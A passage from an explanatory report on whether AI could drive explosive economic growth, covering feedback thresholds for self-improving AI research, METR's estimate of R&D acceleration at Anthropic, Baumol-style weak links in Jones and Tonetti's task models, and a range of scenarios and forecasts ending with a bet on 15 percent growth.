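Both figures are above 1 but uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both requirements held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability requirement held in 37 percent, only the efficiency requirement in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli says the 49 percent should not be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs and the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

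Efficiency is the more likely obstacle and the harder one to measure. The four estimates of efficiency gains range from 9 percent a year to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, and most of the measured gains since 2012 depended on scale. If efficiency gains require ever larger computers, they might run out in a loop with fixed hardware.

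The high capability estimate is less well supported than it looks. It assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The test tasks take up to 16 hours, but a research project can take months. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test. A model could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

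### How long each round takes

Equations such as dS/dt = S^(2−β) treat improvement as continuous. In practice, AI researchers have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". He proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the total improvement to grow without bound.

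Suppose each round doubles the speed of AI researchers, the first takes two years, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The singularity then comes after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. Progress speeds up for almost four years and then continues at one doubling a month. There is no singularity, but AI researchers still become about 4,000 times faster each year.

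Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. He expects growth to start as a human-speed exponential, accelerate, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Extrapolating the acceleration to a singularity would therefore be a mistake for any feedback loop, including the economic one.

Generation times also differ between fields. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI agent adjusting the software around it, to decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Hardware is the main reason the thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' model are low, but some hardware improvements take the longest. The thresholds therefore indicate the direction of long-run growth but predict its timing poorly.

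### Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies already use their models for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying the effect of this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

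Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

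Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than deciding what to research.

The speed-up so far comes mainly from AI helping people. Globaia reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

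*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the September 2026 result of Anthropic's own measure of automation. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories, and Claude models rated how far AI had automated each one. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The share of work that Claude leads rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

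The rise is striking, but the rating comes from the company's own models, and 26 percent is not the growth model's f_S. If people still have to supervise each task, adding computers does not increase research output proportionally. Even if we counted the full 26 percent as automated and assumed 5 percent in every other sector, the sum would be about 0.6, well short of 1.

A doubled pace of improvement is also not evidence that progress will keep accelerating. If 80 percent of METR's estimated speed-up is due to AI, AI has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. In the simplest model, where λ is 1, that equals having 1.7 times as many researchers. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so AI has added roughly as much research effort as seven months of hiring. If AI's contribution stopped growing, the gain would gradually fade as ideas got harder to find.

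METR and Anthropic both studied research at one company and did not measure the effect on GDP. Such research enters Davidson and colleagues' condition only through software. Better models raise GDP when other firms use them to produce more, and they start the economic loop only if enough of that output pays for more computers. A company could double the pace of its research without changing most of the economy.

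## How tasks that are hard to automate slow growth

If AI made some kinds of work almost free, total output would still depend on the other kinds. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) used the idea to help explain why income per person is more than 50 times as high in the richest countries as in the poorest.

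### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity rises in some kinds of work but not in others. Suppose 100 workers make shoes or cut hair, and people always want one pair of shoes for every haircut. At first, each worker can produce one pair of shoes or one haircut per day. Then better machines repeatedly double the number of shoes a worker can make.

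| Pairs per shoemaker | Shoemakers | Hairdressers | Daily output of each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first doubling raises output by a third, but the third doubling raises it by only 11 percent. Haircuts also become more expensive relative to shoes, because salons have to match the wages that shoemakers can earn even though hairdressers work no faster. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Workers and spending move towards the work that improves slowly, and the growth of the whole economy falls towards that work's growth rate.

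A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

Automating some tasks in a job can make the people who do the rest more valuable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks.

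### A model with many tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a task model to measure how much this matters. Output depends on the amount of each task done:

1/Y^p = a₁/Y₁^p + a₂/Y₂^p + ..., where p = (1 − σ)/σ

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the first two tasks, a₁ and a₂ reflect their importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, p is positive, so if the economy does very little of one task, that task's term becomes very large and makes Y small, no matter how much the economy does of the other tasks.

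People and machines can both do any given task:

amount of a task = m × machines + h × workers

Here m is a machine's productivity at that task and h is a worker's. A firm automates the task when m/h exceeds the cost of a machine divided by the cost of a worker. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite studies that estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and they treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks, so capital and labour replace each other more easily than tasks do.

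### The gain from unlimited automation

Suppose AI could do some group of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If markets are competitive, the group's part of the right-hand side of the output equation equals its share of total costs, s. Unlimited output of these tasks reduces their part to zero. The right-hand side, and therefore 1/Y^p, falls to (1 − s) times its old value. Solving for Y gives:

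new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume it accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. The table gives the factor by which output rises in each case, and in a third case where AI takes over half of all inputs.

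| σ | Software, 2% | Cognitive work, one third | Half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With σ at 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by only about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent). Conversable Economist also reports 19 percent, from a more recent article by Jones, but for a case where cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. In that case, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2.

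These gains are small partly because, in the formula, the replaced workers stay idle. If the economy could spread the freed third of its inputs evenly over the remaining tasks, it would do 50 percent more of each. Output would then rise by 78 percent instead of 19 percent (1.19 × 1.5 = 1.78). Office workers cannot all become electricians or nurses at once, so 19 percent is more realistic for the first few years and 78 percent for later.

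The same calculation applies to research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that research steps which are hard to improve limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. Charles Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI could do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up half of research costs, the formula gives 35 percent more research output at a σ of 0.3. With β at 3, that would eventually raise the level of productivity by about 10 percent, but would not raise its long-run growth rate.

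### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain TFP growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023. A firm automates a task at the point where a machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. If a machine improves 3.6 percent a year, the cost of its task halves in about 19 years. This gives:

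TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital share × machines' extra improvement

Total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This difference contributed about 1.3 points to TFP growth, slightly more than the total, so the growth common to all tasks was about −0.1 points.

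They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become like the shoes in Baumol's economy. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements would have mattered less and less. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would not have happened.

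They needed to know when firms automated each task to calculate this, but no statistics record it, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

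The results depend heavily on these dates:

| Assumption | Machines' extra improvement (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not reported |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row undermines the result most. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines may have improved barely faster than people, and the minimum loss would be close to zero. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called using ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times, which would reveal random errors but not a consistent bias.

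The estimates also rely on the assumption that firms first automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Arithmetic is slow work for people but was easy to automate, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard to automate.

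### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with β set to 3. In their model, new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as production, so automation spreads through both together.

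They simulate this economy from 2020. If machines keep improving at the historical rate, growth in output per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the text, though their graph shows it reaching 2.5 percent by about 2060. Income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The January draft put that gain at 19 percent, so these numbers are unsettled.

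In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. They improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output reaches a singularity around 2060. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in this case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

In the faster simulation, an explosion in growth takes about 40 years even with fast improvement everywhere. The simulation's dates are not forecasts, because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, and growth would have passed 5 percent by now.

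The two simulations differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold for hyperbolic growth. Jones and Tonetti approximate the strength of the feedback as:

feedback = (growth in people's productivity + x/(1 − σ)) / output growth

Here x is the automation rate, the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks each year. People's productivity grows 0.5 percent a year and output grows 3 percent, including population growth. In the historical case, with x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, the feedback is about 0.98, just below the threshold of 1. With x at 4 percent, as in the computer case, it is about 2.1. Raising σ to 0.5 in the historical case would also raise the feedback above the threshold, to 1.3.

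A more exact calculation gives a feedback of 0.95 in the historical case, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year. That rate is sensitive to small changes in the feedback, since 0.90 would imply 9 percent. But the economy approaches its long-run rate so slowly that the difference would hardly matter this century.

### Tasks that machines never learn

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

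If machines eventually learn every task, growth explodes, as in other models of full automation. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, which lies between these cases, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The three cases are indistinguishable for 75 years in the simulation that continues past patterns.

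Even if some tasks can never be automated, output could grow a great deal before those tasks limit growth. In the model, people now do about 19 percent of tasks. If they all moved to the last 3 percent, each remaining task would have about six times as many workers, and fewer scarce tasks would hold back output. Together, these effects could raise output about 14-fold ((19/3)^(1/0.7)) without people getting any better at their work.

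How much the last unautomated tasks slow growth also depends on what they produce. A step in chipmaking that only people can do would limit the number of chips, and therefore the number of AI workers. A need for human kindergarten teachers would limit only the supply of kindergarten classes, so machines could go on building machines while a growing share of household spending went to teachers. The model does not capture this difference because every task in it is essential to all output.

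### More code, fewer releases

Programming provides a test of weak links because AI has sped up some stages of it much more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who might have been using AI privately.

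The researchers studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
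| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. For comparison, at that elasticity, the formula for unlimited automation would give 26 percent more releases if writing code were half the cost of a release and became free.

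More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If people's attention is the limit, automating code review would not remove that limit.

The study supports a low σ over short periods but is weaker evidence about the long run. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since AI tools can write long programs where short ones would do. The researchers could not measure quality directly, and they did not observe software that companies write for internal use. Companies also had little time to reorganise around the newest tools. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent. The agents that work alongside developers added 20 percent, partly because they also helped with later stages, so the weak link can move as AI improves.

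### Whether the drag is overrated

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that the past is a good guide to how long they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model's parameters come from more than 40 years of data, although the most important news about AI is from the last few years. The model also assumes that one stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas Coey expects researchers to concentrate on the tasks that hold back output, since those would pay best. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it assumes AI leaves the idea production function unchanged. AI might raise φ by helping scientists combine earlier work, or λ by helping them choose better projects.

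Responding to an earlier draft, Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third input, which firms could accumulate much faster than human labour, but concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. Adding digital workers changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they took over tasks sooner or became cheaper faster than other machines, which is roughly what the computer simulation assumes.

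Epoch AI built a different model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which combines investment in AI, the growth of computing and the automation of tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) conclude from it that Baumol effects are overrated. With the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Even with much stronger bottlenecks, growth usually still accelerates sharply within the first five years.

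The elasticity (σ) in GATE is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's, but that is only part of the explanation. Suppose AI does 30 percent of the tasks that people do now, in unlimited amounts, and the workers move to the remaining tasks. Leaving ordinary capital aside, output can rise about 2.5-fold if σ is 0.6 and 1.7-fold if it is 0.3. If this took five years, growth would average 20 percent a year in the first case and 11 percent in the second. If it took fifty years, the same gains would add less than 2 percentage points a year. Growth can therefore be very fast for a while even if the total gain is limited.

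GATE's predictions are a reason for caution. The model predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They added obstacles, including uncertain returns for investors and workers who cannot change tasks, and growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. The model probably overstates the speed of automation because it leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI and the robots needed for physical work. But it also leaves out TFP growth, which would make output grow faster.

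### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation can overcome the drag from weak links, and Jones and Tonetti's equations show why. If machines keep up with demand for the tasks they do, and labour's share of income is stable, automation adds about x/(1 − σ) to annual growth. This is because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks each year and so get more of each done.

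| Fall in people's share of tasks each year (x) | Growth if σ = 0.1 | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 50% |

If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a constant rate. Growth keeps accelerating only if x keeps rising. Based on ChatGPT's dates for when tasks were automated, x has fallen slightly since 2000 in business as a whole, though it has risen in software.

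Estimates of σ differ, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 less than doubles growth at any given speed of automation. At a σ of 0.3, explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require people's share of tasks to halve about every three years, compared with every 40 years in the past. The larger disagreement is over whether automation can happen that fast. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly based on the expectation that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030, and suggests that Jones's model would give similar growth with that assumption.

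The evidence on how quickly AI will automate tasks is mixed. AI models can complete increasingly long tasks, and the data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But benchmarks mostly test work on computers, and physical tasks have often taken longer to automate than expected. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

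How soon the last tasks matter depends on how quickly the others are automated. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, automating the rest at the historical rate would take more than a century. It would take only about nine years if people's share of tasks fell fast enough to produce explosive growth. Growth would then slow sharply, but the economy would already be more than ten times as large.

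## Forecasts of AI's effect over the next decade or two

How much AI adds to output over the next decade or two depends on how many tasks it takes over, how soon, and how much it saves on each. Economists who expect a small effect usually multiply a few estimates of this kind. Larger models use similar estimates but also account for firms investing and workers changing jobs. The results range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of 15 percent, and some people in the AI industry expect more.

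### The task-share formula

Suppose proofreading makes up 1 percent of a firm's costs, and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper. The firm can now produce the same output for 0.3 percent less. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this to a whole economy with competitive markets. A small saving on a task raises TFP by the percentage saved times the task's share of total costs. Adding up all the tasks gives:

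TFP gain = share of tasks AI could do × share of those worth automating × average saving × labour share

The labour share is there because the savings are on labour, which is only part of total costs.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this formula to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in the same year and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026, compares their inputs:

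| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 10 |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for every input, and although none is more than three times his, the differences multiply. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Acemoglu thought most tasks exposed to AI had little value or were beyond what AI could yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel used ratings of what GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, could do with extra software built around it. Today's models can do many tasks that GPT-4 could not, so neither set of inputs describes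 the next decade.

The formula gives a total gain, and converting it into a growth rate requires a guess about how quickly firms will adopt AI. If adoption took five years instead of ten, Acemoglu's estimated total gain of 0.66 percent would add 0.13 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.07. Growth would then return to its earlier rate, because the gain is a level effect.

The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it omits any gain from new products. If AI helped researchers find ideas faster, TFP could keep growing faster after firms had finished adopting AI. Aghion and Bunel expected their gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. A TFP figure also excludes the extra output from new capital, which matters a great deal if AI moves work from people to machines.

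### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and adds capital, unemployment and research. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and so has an interest in how people see AI's potential. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

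The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI can do only their tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers, does work that AI cannot do. For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose how much AI can do, how often firms use it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a person instead of helping one. Four other features turn these choices into a forecast:

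- Tasks are hard to substitute for each other, with σ at 0.5.
- Investors supply more capital when its return rises.
- Workers who lose cognitive jobs need time to find other kinds of work.
- Research spending rises with GDP.

The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. Shares of tasks are shares of all the work people did in 2024, weighted by pay.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
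|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks actually done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
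| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 percent. AI adds less than half a percentage point in the modest scenario and more than 13 percentage points in the extreme one, in which it does almost half of all cognitive work.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could do 14 percent of people's tasks and firms used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. With the savings that Korinek and colleagues assume for that date, the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.3 percent. If that is right, AI had already delivered nearly half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. The extreme scenario would require the share of tasks done with AI to rise about 21-fold in three and a half years.

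The figures for savings per task are cautious, given the evidence. In field trials and studies of leading firms, AI made people roughly 35 to 57 percent more productive at a task. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier estimated from conversations with Claude that it makes people about five times as productive. According to TIME, they concluded that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth if firms adopted them fully within a decade.

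GDP rises much more than TFP because AI attracts capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI, which accounts for about 5 of the 8.3 percentage points of extra GDP. The result depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured for AI. In the extreme scenario, if capital is hard to expand, GDP ends up 21 percent higher than without AI and the average wage 9 percent lower. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP ends up 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

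Faster research contributes almost nothing. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030. Research spending rises by about a third along with GDP, but with β close to 3 this eventually adds only about 10 percent to the stock of ideas, mostly decades later. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a lower bound because the scenarios take the pace of AI progress as given. They leave out the feedback from automated research that can produce a singularity in the model Korinek worked on with Davidson and colleagues.

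In this model, if AI eventually did all cognitive work at almost no cost, and workers and investors had time to adjust, GDP would be about seven times as high as it would be without AI. Growth of 15 percent a year could therefore last about 16 years. It would then fall back to around 2 percent unless robots took over physical work, which the model leaves out.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

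### What AI company leaders expect

People in the AI industry have made forecasts close to or beyond the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could be 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. In August 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post.

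Moll and Imas interpret Douglas's remark as growth of 100 percent a year, but the remark gives no doubling time. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of only 15 percent a year.

In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that AI will get "really, really good" but will spread through the economy more slowly than it improves.

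Growth rates are easier to judge when converted to income levels. The table shows what a household income of $100,000 today would become at each inflation-adjusted growth rate.

| Annual growth | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $135,000 | $181,000 |
| 2.5% | $145,000 | $210,000 |
| 3.5% | $168,000 | $281,000 |
| 5% | $208,000 | $432,000 |
| 10% | $418,000 | $1.7 million |
| 15% | $814,000 | $6.6 million |
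| 30% | $5.1 million | $262 million |

Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate this implies. Doubling average income in that time would be remarkable, but it requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten to double income.

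They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They nevertheless think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. They think AI insiders may expect too much growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, want it to be true, or find the mathematics of growth models seductive. These explanations do not themselves show that the insiders' forecasts are wrong.

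In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that poorer economies have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. These cases show that people can build factories, roads and cities at that pace. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the richest economies would have to find new things to produce.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

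Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows growth of 10 percent or more. They argue that such growth would happen soon only if five conditions all held.

One objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that AI would have to automate work quickly and throughout the economy, whereas earlier technologies spread slowly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the United States until 1920. The best reply is that automation need not reach the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of people's tasks and no physical work, yet growth exceeds 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that partial automation can cause a short surge in growth if it happens in less than about ten years.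 This reply still requires fast automation. AI may spread faster than electricity did because it can reach users through computers they already own, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Suppose half of spending goes to automated goods whose output grows 20 percent a year, and the other half to goods whose output grows 2 percent. GDP then grows 11 percent a year. If the automated goods become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, GDP growth falls to 3.8 percent. Moll and Imas expect demand to remain for things that AI cannot fully produce, including services that people value because a person provides them and goods made from scarce materials.

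Forecasts based on past automation show how much weak links could limit growth. Coey cites a simulation by Jones and Tonetti in which AI raises output by only about 4 percent by 2040. The strongest reply is that growth can be rapid before spending shifts. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are hard to substitute, so weak links already slow growth in their model, but growth still reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario. Weak links are therefore a stronger objection to decades of double-digit growth than to a few years of it.

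Firms will invest only if they expect someone to buy the extra output. In the extreme scenario, total pay is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. If the owners of capital saved most of that income and sales were weak, firms would have little reason to expand. But owners can also spend it on machines and data centres, which count towards GDP as consumer goods do. When Potlogea and Ho made investors' returns uncertain in GATE, growth was lower but still above 10 percent.

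Governments could also support demand. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, would replace the income that cognitive workers lose in the extreme scenario. They add that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Their model assumes that weak demand never holds back output, so its 15 percent growth is not evidence that demand would keep up.

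The condition that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value is easier to meet than it sounds. A single attack that destroyed 5 percent of a year's output would be a disaster, but growth could resume the next year. To reduce average growth from 15 percent to 10, attacks would have to cause new and lasting losses of about 4 percent of output every year, roughly the fall in American GDP during the 2007–2009 recession. Fear of attacks could do more damage than the attacks themselves if it slowed adoption by making firms reluctant to give AI access to their systems.

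Lastly, Moll and Imas argue that AI would have to automate research and so cause explosive growth in technology. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than through research, which AI leaders such as Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, emphasize. The extreme scenario illustrates this, since growth reaches 15 percent while the stock of ideas barely changes. However, Anthropic thinks AI good enough for that scenario would probably have to improve itself. AI research would then have to speed up greatly, even if research in other fields did not.

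The forecast depends on five conditions that are likely to occur together, because AI good enough to automate research would probably also be better at awkward jobs and at defending computer systems. If each condition had a 70 percent chance, all five would therefore hold more often than the 17 percent of the time expected if they were independent. Some also need to hold only in part. Fast automation is the hardest condition to do without, since several of the replies depend on it.

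AI could achieve a lot even if GDP grows slowly. Moll and Imas note that GDP may miss part of AI's benefits, and Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could accelerate enormously while real GDP growth hardly changes.

### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money against explosive growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The participants, who do not include Imas, agreed to these terms on 15–16 August 2026.

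| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

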